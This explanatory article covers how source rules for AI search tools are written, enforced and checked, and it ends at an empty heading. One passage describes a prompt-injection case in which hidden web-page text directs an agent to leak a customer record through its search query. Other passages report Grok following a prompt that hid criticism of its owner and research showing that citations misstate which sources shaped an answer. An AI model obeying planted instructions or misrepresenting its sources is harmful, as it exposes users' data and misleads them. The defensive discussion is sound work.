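# Rules on which sources an AI system may use, and how they are enforced and checked

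## How an AI system obtains and uses evidence

A language model is a program that writes text using patterns learned from a very large body of earlier writing. Most assistants built on language models can also search the web, open pages, or read files that people give them. The people who deploy or question these assistants often want to influence where the answers come from. For example, a hospital may want its assistant to use only government health sites, and a lawyer may want the assistant to use only the forty contracts in one folder. A source rule is a stated restriction or preference of this kind. A source is any identifiable origin of information, such as a website, a document, a database, or a dated version of one of these.

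Most source rules take only a line or two to write, but checking whether an answer followed one is harder, for two reasons. Information reaches an answer by several routes, and a rule may cover only one of them. "Using" a source can mean that a search returned it, that the model read it, that it changed the answer, or that the answer cites it.

### The routes into an answer

The first source of evidence is trained-in knowledge, the information a model absorbed during training, which it can use without retrieving any pages. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, says that Claude searches for things like news, prices and changeable facts about companies, but directly answers questions about things like established facts and the fundamentals of science. A model that has a search tool may therefore answer without using it.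 *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 13,929 answers that search-enabled models gave to real users in March and April 2025. According to the logs, Google's Gemini models visited no websites for 34% of their answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o visited none for 24%. The exact rates matter less than the behaviour, because newer models have replaced these and the logs may have been incomplete. Anthropic's page still describes answering without searching as normal.

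A web search returns a list of results, each usually with a title, an address and a snippet of text. The model may then open some of the listed pages, or none.

OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide to models that search at length and write a report, describes four ways to give a model private material. A developer can paste text into the prompt, upload files to a vector store (an index that finds passages close in meaning to a query), link an application such as Dropbox or Gmail, or connect a database through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models access to outside data.

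An AI system can also obtain evidence through code, a route that is easy to overlook. In newer versions of Claude's search tool, the model writes a small program that runs the search and filters the results. Only the filtered results reach the context window, the text available to the model as it writes.

The last two routes, stored memory and reports from other agents, matter most in research agents, which search, open pages and write a report over many steps without a person directing each one. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans the work and saves the plan to memory, because the system truncates its context beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The lead agent then creates subagents, which search in parallel and send back their findings. It therefore writes partly from reports about pages it may never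 have seen. Each subagent has its own tools and prompt, so a source rule given only to the lead agent does not apply to the subagents that read the pages.

### One question and its rules

The following sections use an example from OpenAI's documentation for its web search tool. A developer asks how doctors use semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, to treat diabetes. The request lists five domains that the search may use: PubMed (a database of medical papers), ClinicalTrials.gov (a registry of trials), and the websites of the World Health Organization and two US agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It also lists three that the search may not use: Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia.

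The first list is an allowlist, or whitelist, which names the only sources the system may use. The second is a blocklist, or exclusion list, which names sources the system may not use and allows all others. Taken literally, the blocklist has no effect here, because none of the three blocked sites is among the five allowed ones. OpenAI may have included it just to show the format. Providers differ on the format and on whether one request may contain both lists.

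Two other common kinds of rule are preference rules, which rank or weight the permitted sources without forbidding any, and closed-corpus rules, which require the whole answer to come from a fixed set of documents. The kinds of rule differ most clearly in how they treat a source that nobody thought to mention, such as a newspaper article about semaglutide.

| Kind of rule | Semaglutide version | The newspaper article |
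|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Only the five health domains | Excluded |
| Blocklist | Anything except Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia | Permitted |
| Preference rule | Peer-reviewed research and health agencies first | Permitted, but behind those |
| Closed corpus | Only the trial reports in one folder | Excluded, unless a copy is in the folder |

A closed corpus is stricter than a search tool's allowlist in one way that the table does not show. With a closed corpus, the content of the answer must come from the corpus and not from the model's training, whereas an allowlist only limits where the system may search.

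The same OpenAI page contains a second request about semaglutide, on its economic impact. The developer asks the model to prioritise peer-reviewed research, health organisations, regulators and drug companies' earnings reports, but supplies no domain list. This is an instruction-only rule, which relies entirely on the model's compliance, so nothing would stop the model from opening a marketing blog instead. The five-domain allowlist uses tool-level enforcement, in which software outside the model blocks the sources the rule excludes. The model cannot open a Reddit thread through that tool, even if the thread would be helpful.

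Tool-level enforcement is the firmer of the two, but it is also narrower. A list of web addresses can only approximate a category like "peer-reviewed", which is not a domain. The list also applies only to the tool the developer attached it to. If the developer also connects a Dropbox folder that contains a saved Wikipedia article, the web filter does not apply to the article. The filter also misses second-hand content, which is material from an excluded source that arrives through a permitted one. For example, a paper on PubMed that quotes patients' Reddit posts about semaglutide would pass a filter that excludes Reddit.

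### Retrieved, read, influential, cited

An AI system may retrieve, read, rely on and cite different sets of sources. Suppose the semaglutide search retrieves ten sources from the five allowed domains. The model opens and reads two of them, an FDA label and a paper on PubMed. Without the label, the model would have written a different sentence about dosage, but the paper only repeats what it would have written anyway. In the finished answer, the model cites the label and a World Health Organization page that it never opened.

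OpenAI's tool records part of this sequence. It logs a search, the opening of a page and a text search within a page as separate actions. On request, it also returns a list of sources, which is often longer than the list of citations in the answer. OpenAI describes this list both as the addresses the search retrieved and as those the model consulted, although retrieval and consultation are separate stages. It is more useful to define a consulted source narrowly, as one whose content the model received during the task, whether or not the answer cites it. A source counts if the model received even a snippet of its content, but not if it received only the address.

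Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, on facts that had changed after its training ended. With its normal web search, Luna read only the search snippets, without opening any page, in 53.6% of the episodes in which it searched. In one of these episodes, the prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over in March, but Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none, confirmed the claim and cited PayPal's own site.

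Snippets are usually good enough. Luna got 93.5% of the plain questions right, excluding those it declined to answer. How often a model relies on snippets alone also depends heavily on the set-up. When Walters and colleagues gave seven model configurations a fixed menu of search results, the share of episodes with no opened page ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%, and Luna's share fell to 9.9%. But across the seven, answers were out of date in 6.4% of the snippet-only episodes, compared with 1.3% of those in which the model opened a page and cited it. Harder questions could explain part of that difference. A more direct test used 50 false claims about which club a player belonged to. Google's gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of them when it had to find the right page in the menu, and none when the researchers put the same page into its prompt.

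An AI system can also read a source without being influenced by it. A source influences an answer if changing or removing its content would change the answer or its probability. Walters and colleagues gave smaller open models a fact sheet that named a player's old club and a current Wikipedia page that named the new one, then tracked both clubs' internal scores through the network's layers. In the cases that qwen3-8b got wrong, the new club scored higher in some earlier layers, but the old club overtook it in the last ones. The page had changed the internal scores, but the user would still have received the old club as the answer.

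A model can settle on what to write and then cite a source because its wording matches, so a citation may not show which source influenced the answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a 7-billion-parameter model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited the article on him. They then copied four words of that answer to the end of another passage in the model's context, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. Over three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, planted words drew the citation away for 14.8%, 14.0% and 9.1% of claims, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan read this as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions. However, they measured how often citations follow matching words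 that somebody has planted, and the rate of unfaithful citations in ordinary use may differ.

Some systems separate writing from citing by design. In the research system that Anthropic describes, a separate citation agent receives the finished report and the documents, and works out where the citations should go. These citations may well support each sentence accurately, but they cannot show which document led the lead agent to write it.

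A source can also influence an answer without being cited, which is harder to see from outside. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) took one answer from a 3-billion-parameter model and regenerated it with each source document removed in turn. Removing any one of seven uncited documents shifted the output, while removing one of the cited documents made little difference. This is a single example, and their cut-off flags about half of the documents as influential by design, so the result illustrates the mismatch between citation and influence but does not measure it.

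Counts of visited and cited sites exist for more systems, but they are easy to misread. For Perplexity's Sonar models, Strauss and colleagues found a median of ten relevant sites in each answer's log and five in its citations. They treat every site in the log as one that the model read. But Luna often stopped at snippets, so Sonar may never have opened some of the sites it did not cite. The difference between ten and five probably includes both sites it did not read and sites it read but did not cite. The logs were also incomplete, as 7% of GPT-4o's citations pointed to addresses that did not appear in its search log.

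A model can read three Wikipedia snippets and rely on one of them, yet give an answer with no Wikipedia link. Someone who blocks Wikipedia to keep its claims out of the answer therefore needs the rule to prevent Wikipedia from influencing it, and checking the citations is not enough to confirm that the rule does so.

### Why people set source rules

Reliability is the most familiar reason for rules about sources. Human testers of Anthropic's research system noticed that early versions kept choosing content farms, sites written to rank well in search engines, over academic PDFs and personal blogs that ranked lower. Anthropic reports that adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped. This guidance was a preference rule that relied on instructions alone.

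Protecting confidential data calls for a different kind of rule, one that limits which sources an AI system may use in the same task. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer records and searches the web. An attacker could hide text on a web page telling the model to include the current customer's record in its next search query. If the model follows that instruction, the record leaves the company. OpenAI suggests splitting the work into phases, first with web search and no private data, then with the private data and no web search.

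Licensing matters to publishers because they depend on credit and payment when an AI system answers from their work. Strauss and colleagues note that the BBC threatened Perplexity with legal action in June 2025 over its use of BBC content. A company that deploys a research agent may therefore want to exclude publications it has no licence to use, even reliable ones.

Other rules limit an AI system to evidence that was available by a past date. For example, a test of whether a model could have forecast semaglutide's sales from 2020 evidence must exclude everything that appeared later, including later edits to existing pages. The model's training is an obstacle because its data may include the actual sales.

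WebGPT is an early, well-documented case of source rules motivated by fair testing. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote passages from the pages it opened. When it stopped browsing, it had to write its answer from only the question and the quotes it had collected. It could no longer see pages it had opened but not quoted, so what it could cite was tied much more closely to what it had read than in many later systems.

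Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum on Reddit, and one of the main tests compared WebGPT's answers with the forum's highest-voted ones. A model that could find the original thread could copy the answer. Nakano and colleagues therefore removed every search result and link that led to Reddit or Quora before the model saw the page, which is a blocklist with tool-level enforcement. They also added a filter that checked each page's content. If a page shared a run of ten words with the question, or with the reference answer where there was one, the browser showed an error message instead of the page. This could catch a copy of a thread on another site but not a paraphrase, and neither filter affected what GPT-3 had already learned in training. Human judges preferred WebGPT's answer to the top Reddit answer 69% of the time.

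WebGPT also had a preference rule, but followed it less reliably. The researchers told the people who demonstrated browsing and compared answers to favour trustworthy references, then trained the model on those demonstrations and comparisons. The model still sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages when asked questions built around popular misconceptions, which differed from the questions in its training. OpenAI also warned in its announcement that a capable enough model would pick sources that people find convincing, even where they give an unfair picture of the evidence.

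## How source rules are written

Most source rules permit or deny a source based on attributes such as its domain, path, date, author or document type. WebGPT's filters, for example, checked a page's address and wording to decide whether to let it through. A rule may also rank the sources it permits. A complete rule gives a decision for every source the system could encounter.

Rules written in everyday language rarely cover every source, so the software needs a default for the rest. A blocklist allows any source it doesn't list (default-allow), while an allowlist blocks any source it doesn't list (default-deny). An outdated blocklist lets in a newly registered content farm, and an outdated allowlist shuts out a health agency's guidance after it moves to a new domain. The choice of default depends on whether letting bad material into the answer would do more harm than keeping good material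 out.

A rule also needs to cover sources with missing attributes. For example, "nothing after 2020" doesn't settle whether an undated page is allowed. In August 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, announced domain and date filters for its web search tool in *Web Search in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds domain and published date filtering* (2026). A longer AWS post, *Domain and publish date filters for Web Search on AgentCore*, explains that the date filter drops any result without a recognised publication date, and the domain filter drops any result without a recognisable domain. AWS accepts that developers may get fewer results.

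### When two rules match the same page

Suppose a developer blocks Wikipedia but permits its article on semaglutide. Both rules match the article, so the result depends on how the system resolves conflicts. If denials override permissions, the system blocks the article. If the most specific rule takes precedence, the system permits it, because a rule about one article is narrower than a rule about a whole site. If the first matching rule takes precedence, the system applies whichever rule the developer listed first.

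Designers of access-control systems, which decide who may open which file, worked through these choices long before AI search. XACML, a standard from the industry consortium OASIS, requires policy writers to name a combining algorithm for each policy, such as "deny-overrides" or "first-applicable". Besides Permit and Deny, XACML can return NotApplicable, when no rule matched, or Indeterminate, when the software could not evaluate a rule, for instance because a required date was missing. Whoever installs the system must decide how to handle these last two results.

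Cedar, a policy language that Amazon released as open source in 2023, offers no such choice. It denies a request unless some policy permits it, and a single matching "forbid" defeats any number of permissions. The order of the policies has no effect. An author who wants an exception has to write it into the prohibition itself:

```
permit (principal, action, resource);

forbid (principal, action, resource)
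when { resource.domain == "wikipedia.org" }
unless { resource.path == "/wiki/Semaglutide" };
```

The first policy permits everything, which turns Cedar's default-deny into default-allow. The second forbids Wikipedia, apart from one article. In Cedar, a prohibition overrides any permission, so adding a permission cannot reopen a forbidden source. But Cedar skips any policy that it cannot evaluate. If a "forbid" policy compares a page's year with 2020 and the page has no year, Cedar ignores the prohibition and the general permission lets the page through. AWS's search filter also lets denials override permissions, but it excludes undated pages.

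The best-known system in which the most specific rule applies is robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) should leave alone. Under the 2022 standard, RFC 9309, crawlers follow the rule with the longest matching path, and if a rule allowing access ties with one forbidding it, access is allowed. Firewalls, which filter network traffic, commonly apply the first rule that matches. That method is simple for a computer, but a person who adds a rule in the wrong place can cancel one further down without noticing.

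When rules about confidentiality or licensing conflict, it is usually safest to let denials override permissions, so that a permission someone forgot to remove cannot undo a prohibition. For a reading list, where people want exceptions such as the semaglutide article, applying the most specific rule is often closer to what they meant.

### What the search tools accept

The major providers offer developers much simpler controls than XACML or Cedar. Most consist of a list of domains and a choice between allowing and blocking them. Anthropic's *Server tools* sets out the matching rules for Claude's web tools. Google Cloud's *Google Search tool* describes a tool for building agents, and its *Grounding with Google Search* covers a separate feature that adds search to Gemini's answers. TanStack, a maker of open-source software libraries, documents the fields developers can set for Perplexity's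 search service. xAI publishes the parameters for its Grok models.

| Search tool | Lists and limits | What an entry can name | Date filter | Both lists together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Allowed or blocked; no number given | Domain and its subdomains, or a path | None | No: returns an error |
| OpenAI | Allowed or blocked; 100 domains | Domain and its subdomains | None | Unclear: text says "or", sample has both |
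| Google, search grounding | Excluded only; 2,000 domains | Domain | Start and end date | No allowlist to combine |
| Google Cloud, agent tool | 2,000 excluded, 20 "preferred" | Domain | None | Yes: exclusion wins |
| Perplexity | Allowed or blocked; 20 entries | Hostname, path or top-level domain | Recency or date | No |
| xAI | Allowed or excluded; 5 domains | Domain | None for web pages | No |
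| AWS | Included and excluded; 100 domains each | Domain | Start and end date | Yes |

The limits restrict which rules a developer can write. The semaglutide allowlist has five domains, the most that xAI allows. A hospital that has approved thirty journals could not list them all with xAI or Perplexity. Perplexity also accepts top-level domains, so a single entry for .gov would admit every US government site, including those of states and towns. Anthropic states no maximum but warns that a long domain list is the typical cause of its "request too large" error.

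Anthropic rejects any request that contains both a list of allowed domains and a list of blocked ones. This prevents ambiguity, but a developer who wants everything on nih.gov except one subdomain cannot allow the site and block the subdomain, and has to list the wanted subdomains one at a time. OpenAI offers up to 100 allowed domains "or" up to 100 blocked ones, but its example request about semaglutide contains both. Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's search tool on Azure, its cloud service, has the same inconsistency. Neither company explains which list takes precedence where they overlap. A developer can find out by testing a domain that appears in both.

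Field names can also mislead. Google Cloud says its agent tool restricts results to the "preferred domains", though the name suggests that the tool only favors them. The tool also has a list of specific pages to fetch, which takes precedence over the preferred domains. A page on that list can therefore reach the model even if its site isn't a preferred domain, unless the developer has excluded the site.

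The filters available in Google's search grounding depend on whether developers use Gemini through the Gemini API or through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses. According to Google's reference for its programming library, the Gemini API does not let developers exclude domains, and Vertex AI does not let them filter by date range. A developer who wants to exclude both Reddit and everything after 2020 cannot get both filters from either service.

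Even a plain domain name means different things in different products. In Anthropic's tools, `example.com` covers all its subdomains, while `docs.example.com` covers only itself. *Network Access Control*, from Everruns, a small platform for running AI agents, defines `example.com` as that exact domain, and a developer must write `*.example.com` to include the subdomains. Anthropic rejects `*.example.com` as invalid. Anthropic's own tools also differ in how they handle paths. An entry such as `example.com/blog` works in its search tool but never matches anything in its page-fetching tool.

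These details affect the semaglutide example, where some hostnames may be too narrow. OpenAI's allowlist includes www.who.int, but the World Health Organization keeps its repository of publications at iris.who.int. If OpenAI treats subdomains as Anthropic does, the list excludes the repository. Microsoft's version of the request blocks en.wikipedia.org and www.reddit.com, while OpenAI's blocks wikipedia.org and reddit.com. Used without the allowlist, Microsoft's entries would leave the German Wikipedia and old.reddit.com open.

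### Rules from an organisation and from a single request

A company may set one rule for all its staff while a developer sets another for a particular task. AWS combines them so that the request can narrow the company's rule but never widen it. The tool searches only the domains on both allowlists, and it blocks a domain that appears on either blocklist. With allowlists *A* and blocklists *B*, the permitted set is

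(*A*<sub>organisation</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>request</sub>) − (*B*<sub>organisation</sub> ∪ *B*<sub>request</sub>).

In AWS's example, an administrator allows a.com, b.com and c.com, and a request specifies b.com, c.com and d.com. The tool searches b.com and c.com and drops d.com without notice. Everruns applies the same logic across three levels: a base configuration, the agent built on it, and the individual session.

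Anthropic handled the conflict differently in 2025. It stated that a request could only narrow the organisation's list, and that a conflicting request would fail with a validation error. Anthropic's current page for the search tool no longer includes this statement, and Anthropic refers developers to separate documentation for its hosted agents, so the 2025 behaviour may no longer apply everywhere.

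An error is more annoying than a silent drop but also more informative. If a user asks for an answer based on d.com and the tool silently removes that domain, the user may conclude that d.com had nothing relevant. A system that drops domains should at least report which ones.

Combining two allowlists can accidentally remove all restrictions. Suppose the organisation allows only who.int and the request allows only fda.gov. No domain is on both lists, so the tool should search nothing. But in many systems, including Everruns, an empty allowlist means "no restriction", so software that computes the overlap and passes on the empty list would let the tool search the whole web. To prevent this, the software must store "no list" and "a list with nothing on it" as different values.

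### What a list of domains leaves undefined

A domain identifies where a page is served from, but people who write source rules usually care about other things, such as who wrote the text or who checked it. In several common situations, the domain doesn't show these things.

Many authors may publish on one host. In another example, AWS imagines a drug company whose policy allows citations only from the FDA, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and ClinicalTrials.gov. The sample request allows fda.gov, nih.gov and clinicaltrials.gov. PubMed's address is pubmed.ncbi.nlm.nih.gov, so if the filter includes subdomains, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's do, allowing nih.gov also admits abstracts from thousands of journals that the NIH neither writes nor endorses. Similarly, trial sponsors submit the entries on ClinicalTrials.gov, so Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, wrote some of the text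 on that US government site.

Where a platform gives each author a separate path or subdomain, a list of those addresses can solve the problem. For posts on X, which has the same owner as xAI, xAI's *x search* lets a developer filter directly by author, allowing or excluding up to 20 accounts, and set a range of dates. Few websites identify their authors as consistently as X does.

Copies cause the reverse problem, because the same text can appear on many hosts. A newspaper may reprint a Reuters article under licence, so a developer who blocks reuters.com will still receive the article from the newspaper's site. Web archives copy pages on a much larger scale. The Internet Archive's copy of a Reddit thread has an archive.org address, so a block on reddit.com does not cover it. An allowlist can exclude a copy that the developer wants. If the WHO deletes a page on semaglutide, the archive may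 hold the only copy, and a list containing only who.int will exclude it.

Redirects make it unclear which address a rule should test. Academic papers often have a permanent link at doi.org that redirects to the journal's website. An allowlist that includes the journal's domain but not doi.org might refuse the link to a permitted paper. A blocklist that tests only the first address might let a shortened link lead to a blocked site. Testing every address along the way is the strictest approach, but for an allowlist, testing the final address is probably the most practical, since the content comes from there.

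Some sources have no web address. OpenAI's search tool can draw on live feeds for sport, weather and finance, which appear in its list of sources under labels such as "oai-sports". A developer who allows five health sites has not decided whether to allow a finance feed. AWS's rule on results without a recognisable domain would exclude the feed, but other providers could reasonably allow it.

Second-hand content is the hardest case to define, because a rule against Reddit could cover at least three things. It could cover pages that Reddit serves, which a domain list can block. It could cover text from Reddit wherever it appears, which requires software to compare wording, as WebGPT's ten-word filter did. Or it could cover claims that originated on Reddit, even in someone else's words. Taken literally, this last version is almost impossible to follow. If a patient on Reddit mentions a side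 effect that is also on the FDA label, the system would have to ignore the label or work out who reported the side effect first.

Which version of a rule makes sense usually depends on the rule's purpose. If a company excludes a newspaper because it lacks a licence for the articles, its concern is the text, so an unlicensed copy on another site should count as the newspaper, but a fact that others have reported independently should not. A researcher who excludes Reddit because the posts are unreliable may be happy to use a peer-reviewed study of those posts. In a test of forecasting from 2020 evidence, even a paraphrase of later events spoils the result. Including the reason in a rule ("no Reddit, because we need clinically verified claims") makes it easier to decide how to treat copies and quotations that the rule's writer did not foresee.

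Dates have similar problems. AWS filters on when a page was published, while the date that Anthropic attaches to each search result shows when the site was last updated. A Wikipedia article created in 2018 and edited yesterday would pass a filter for pages published no later than 2020, even though it includes yesterday's changes. It is also easy to set the wrong range. AWS describes an investor-relations team that may use only publications from the current quarter, but its sample filter runs from 1 April to 4 August, more than four months. Even if the filter worked as written, it would let in publications from outside the quarter.

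### When no permitted source has the answer

Some questions will have no answer in the permitted sources. For example, the five health domains are unlikely to cover why semaglutide's price rose at a particular pharmacy. A complete source rule therefore includes a fallback, which tells the system what to do when the permitted sources don't have the answer.

The tools themselves give little guidance. If a search matches nothing, Anthropic's tool returns an empty list without an error. This could mean that the information doesn't exist, that it exists only on excluded sites, or that the search missed a permitted page containing it. When Everruns blocks a page, its tool returns a message with the blocked address, so the model can tell the user that the rule was the obstacle. Google Cloud warns that even with search grounding turned on, a response may have no source links, for instance because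 the sources had low relevance, and that such a response is not grounded in search. The user still receives an answer, and the missing links are the main sign that it isn't based on search results.

When the permitted sources do not answer a question, the best default is to tell the user so. With a closed corpus, the system should stop there. A lawyer who asks whether any of forty contracts contains a certain clause needs to be told "no", and a description of what such clauses normally say would only be confusing. Under an ordinary allowlist, the model may reasonably add information from its training if it clearly labels it as such. It could also ask for permission to look further. Anthropic's *Tools* describes a setting for its hosted agents that makes a tool wait for confirmation before each call, so a developer could require a person to approve every page the agent fetches.

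When the permitted sites don't contain an answer, the worst response is to widen the search without telling anyone, because the result looks exactly like an answer that followed the rule. But an assistant that refuses every question it can't answer from five websites will frustrate people, and they may turn to a tool with no source rules. One sentence in the rule can prevent both outcomes: "If the answer is not on these sites, say so, then give your best answer under a separate heading."

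### Who may write the rule

Developers write source rules into an application, administrators write them for an organisation, and users type them into a question. Usually, as in AWS's formula, each later author may narrow what the earlier ones allowed. For example, a user of a hospital's assistant can ask it to use only WHO pages. If the user asks it to check Reddit as well, the assistant should decline and explain that the hospital has restricted its sources.

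In agent systems, the model may also write rules. AWS's tool accepts a new pair of domain lists with every search, and the agent fills them in. This is convenient when an agent moves from a legal question to a medical one, but the model could leave the lists empty by mistake, and the organisation's own list would then be the only firm limit.

Publishers have a different kind of claim to set rules, because their rules cover their own work. Their oldest tool is robots.txt, which dates from 1994. A publisher can use the file to set rules for crawlers by name, and AI companies run separate crawlers for separate purposes, so a newspaper can refuse GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, while admitting OAI-SearchBot, which supplies ChatGPT's search. RFC 9309 states that these rules are not access control, and a crawler that ignores the file can still download the page.

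AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies when a user asks for a page. Perplexity says in its documentation that its user-triggered fetcher generally ignores the file because a person requested the page. This reasoning has some merit, since ordinary browsers don't check robots.txt either. But unlike someone using a browser, a person who reads an AI system's summary may never visit the publisher's page, where they would see its advertisements and subscription offer. Lost visits are a large part of what publishers want to prevent.

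Robots.txt lets publishers specify who may collect a page, but not what collectors may do with it. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, addressed this in September 2025 with its Content Signals Policy, which lets publishers add three signals to robots.txt. One covers search, one covers AI training, and one, called "ai-input", covers putting content into a model to produce an answer. A newspaper could agree to appear in search results about semaglutide but refuse to let a model use its article to write an answer. For websites that let Cloudflare manage the file, the company permitted search, refused training and left ai-input unset. An unset signal neither grants nor refuses permission, so the developers of search assistants still had to choose a default for the use that concerns them most.

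The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, set up a working group called AIPREF in early 2025 to agree on a common vocabulary for such preferences. Its 2025 drafts let a website attach a statement such as "train-ai=n" to a page, either in robots.txt or in a header that the server sends with the page. A header has the advantage of accompanying the individual file, but it does not follow the text onto another website, so a publisher's rules, like a developer's, do not cover syndicated copies and quotations. The group's charter excludes technical enforcement. Like robots.txt, the result will depend on AI companies choosing to comply, or on laws and contracts that oblige them to.

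### Grok's rule about Musk and Trump

A clearly written source rule can still be a bad one. In February 2025, users asked Grok 3, xAI's chatbot, who spread the most misinformation on X. Its visible reasoning showed an instruction from its system prompt, the text a developer gives a model before any conversation. TechCrunch and The Verge reported that the instruction was to ignore all sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Musk owns xAI and was working in Trump's administration at the time.

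Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, confirmed the instruction was real. He wrote that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without asking for approval, and that xAI had removed it once users pointed it out. He said the instruction did not fit the company's values, and argued that the episode showed the benefit of letting users see the prompt.

The rule had no obvious defect as a function. It was a default-allow rule with one denial, and it gave a decision for any source whose claims the model could read. The problem was that it excluded sources for their conclusion, however good their evidence was, so it would have treated a careful study and an anonymous post the same way if they reached that conclusion. On the question users were asking, it removed the evidence that could have counted against two people, one of whom owned the company.

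Selecting sources by what they conclude is sometimes acceptable. Most customers would expect a shop's AI assistant to ignore reviews that favour a competitor, for example. But xAI presented Grok as a truth-seeking assistant for general questions, so its users had no reason to expect an exception for the owner. A useful test is whether whoever wrote a rule would be willing to print it above the answer. "This answer uses only US and international health agencies" would be easy to print, but "This answer leaves out sources that accuse our owner of spreading misinformation" would have told readers about the accusations the rule was meant to keep out.

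Babuschkin's account, if accurate, also suggests that xAI's procedures failed, because one employee could change the evidence available to every user without anyone else reviewing the change. This weakness remained after the rule was gone. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, and xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, saying it had bypassed the company's review process. xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and add checks to stop employees from changing them without review.

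## Filters in search and page-reading tools

Enforcing source rules in an agent's tools requires checks at several points. When an agent researches semaglutide, for example, the software must check the search results, every page the agent opens, every address a website redirects to, and anything the agent downloads with its own code. If the software filters only the search results, the agent can still reach prohibited sources by the other routes.

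### From an address to a decision

The software first normalises the address, or rewrites it in a standard form. Capital letters make no difference in hostnames, for example, so `WHO.int` and `who.int` are the same site, and a domain in Arabic or Chinese script has a second spelling in Latin letters. Without this step, a blocklist would miss a page whose address is spelled differently from the list entry, and an allowlist would wrongly reject it.

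Next, the software compares the hostname with the entries on the list. It should compare the parts between the dots, not just the letters at the end. In a tool that includes subdomains, an entry for who.int should cover iris.who.int but not an unrelated site such as notwho.int.

The search tool then drops the results that fail the check. But a model can also get an address from the user's question, a link on a permitted page, or its training data, so the page-reading tool has to run the same check before it opens a page.

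If the website redirects the request, the software has to follow the redirects one at a time and check each new address before requesting it. Many standard download programs follow redirects automatically and return only the final page, so the software can't check the addresses in between.

If an agent can run code, the developer also has to restrict its network connection, either by allowing connections only to permitted hosts or by cutting off internet access. In an example from Anthropic, Claude uses one tool to fetch web pages and another to run commands on the developer's own computer. The domain lists apply only to the fetching tool, so a command could still download a page from a site they exclude. Network restrictions are usually coarser than a search tool's. Encryption hides the URL path from an ordinary network filter, so the filter can allow or block Wikipedia as a whole but cannot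 allow only the article on semaglutide.

### Filtering before or after ranking

Suppose a search engine ranks every page about semaglutide and keeps the top ten. Two come from the five allowed health domains and eight from pharmacies, newspapers and Reddit. If the tool filters after ranking, it discards those eight and gives the model two results. The page in 14th place may be an FDA safety notice, but it was cut before the filter ran. If the tool filters before ranking, it ranks only pages from the five domains and returns the top ten, including the notice.

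Both methods keep the excluded pages away from the model, so a check for rule violations would find no difference between them. But filtering late leaves out evidence, so the model may tell the user that health agencies have published little on a topic when their pages were just below the cut-off.

Engineers have studied this problem most closely in vector search, which many companies use to search their own documents. The software turns each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. Comparing a query with millions of vectors is slow, so the software usually links each vector to similar ones in a graph and follows these links towards the query. This finds most of the closest passages but can miss some.

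If a share *s* of the passages satisfies the filter and the search keeps *n* candidates, about *s* × *n* results will remain, provided the permitted passages are spread evenly through the ranking. For example, pgvector adds vector search to the PostgreSQL database. It keeps 40 candidates by default, so a filter that matches 10% of the rows leaves about four, according to a copy of its documentation hosted by the database company pgEdge.

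A developer's blog post, *Making HNSW actually work with WHERE clauses*, reports a test on 228,000 films. The developer asked for the ten films closest to a query, and the software applied a language filter after the search. It returned all ten when the filter was English (about 60% of the collection), one or none when it was Japanese (about 3%), and none when it was Korean (about 1%), though the database must have held around 2,000 Korean films. The formula predicts only six English results, but most of the films nearest to the query were in English. This is one person's test of one set-up, but languages with a smaller share of the collection returned fewer results, as the arithmetic predicts.

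The simplest remedy is to collect more candidates. *Generalized Range Filtering Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) describes how Milvus, a vector database, starts with as many candidates as the number of results requested, then doubles that number until enough of them pass the filter. To find ten results when 1% of passages qualify, it would need about 1,000 candidates, which takes seven doublings. pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans* explains that newer versions of pgvector also keep searching but stop at a set limit, so a very narrow filter can still return too few results.

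Filtering first avoids the shortfall. The software looks up all the permitted passages and compares each one with the query, which works best when few passages qualify. According to *RACORN* (2026), a paper on filtered vector search, this is clearly the best method when less than about half a percent of items pass and the software already has a list of them. When most passages qualify, the software has to make far more comparisons, and filtering afterwards becomes competitive. In the tests in *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026), when most items passed, pgvector's late filtering was about as fast as, or slightly faster than, an alternative that filtered early.

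The software can also apply the filter during the search, moving only through permitted passages. According to OpenSearch's *Filtering vector search results*, this method returns the requested number of results if that many exist. But if few passages qualify, the links between them may be too sparse for the search to get from one to the next, as *Benchmarking Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms on Transformer-based Embedding Vectors* (2025) notes.

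These results suggest different methods for different source rules. A blocklist of three websites usually leaves most of the collection, so filtering after ranking removes few results unless those sites dominate the results for a question. An allowlist of five websites leaves very little of the collection, so the software should filter before or during the search. An organisation with a permanent list can build it into the index, which is faster still. But *RACORN* notes that such an index cannot apply a filter that nobody anticipated, such as a restriction a user types into one question.

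### An entry that works in search but not in fetching

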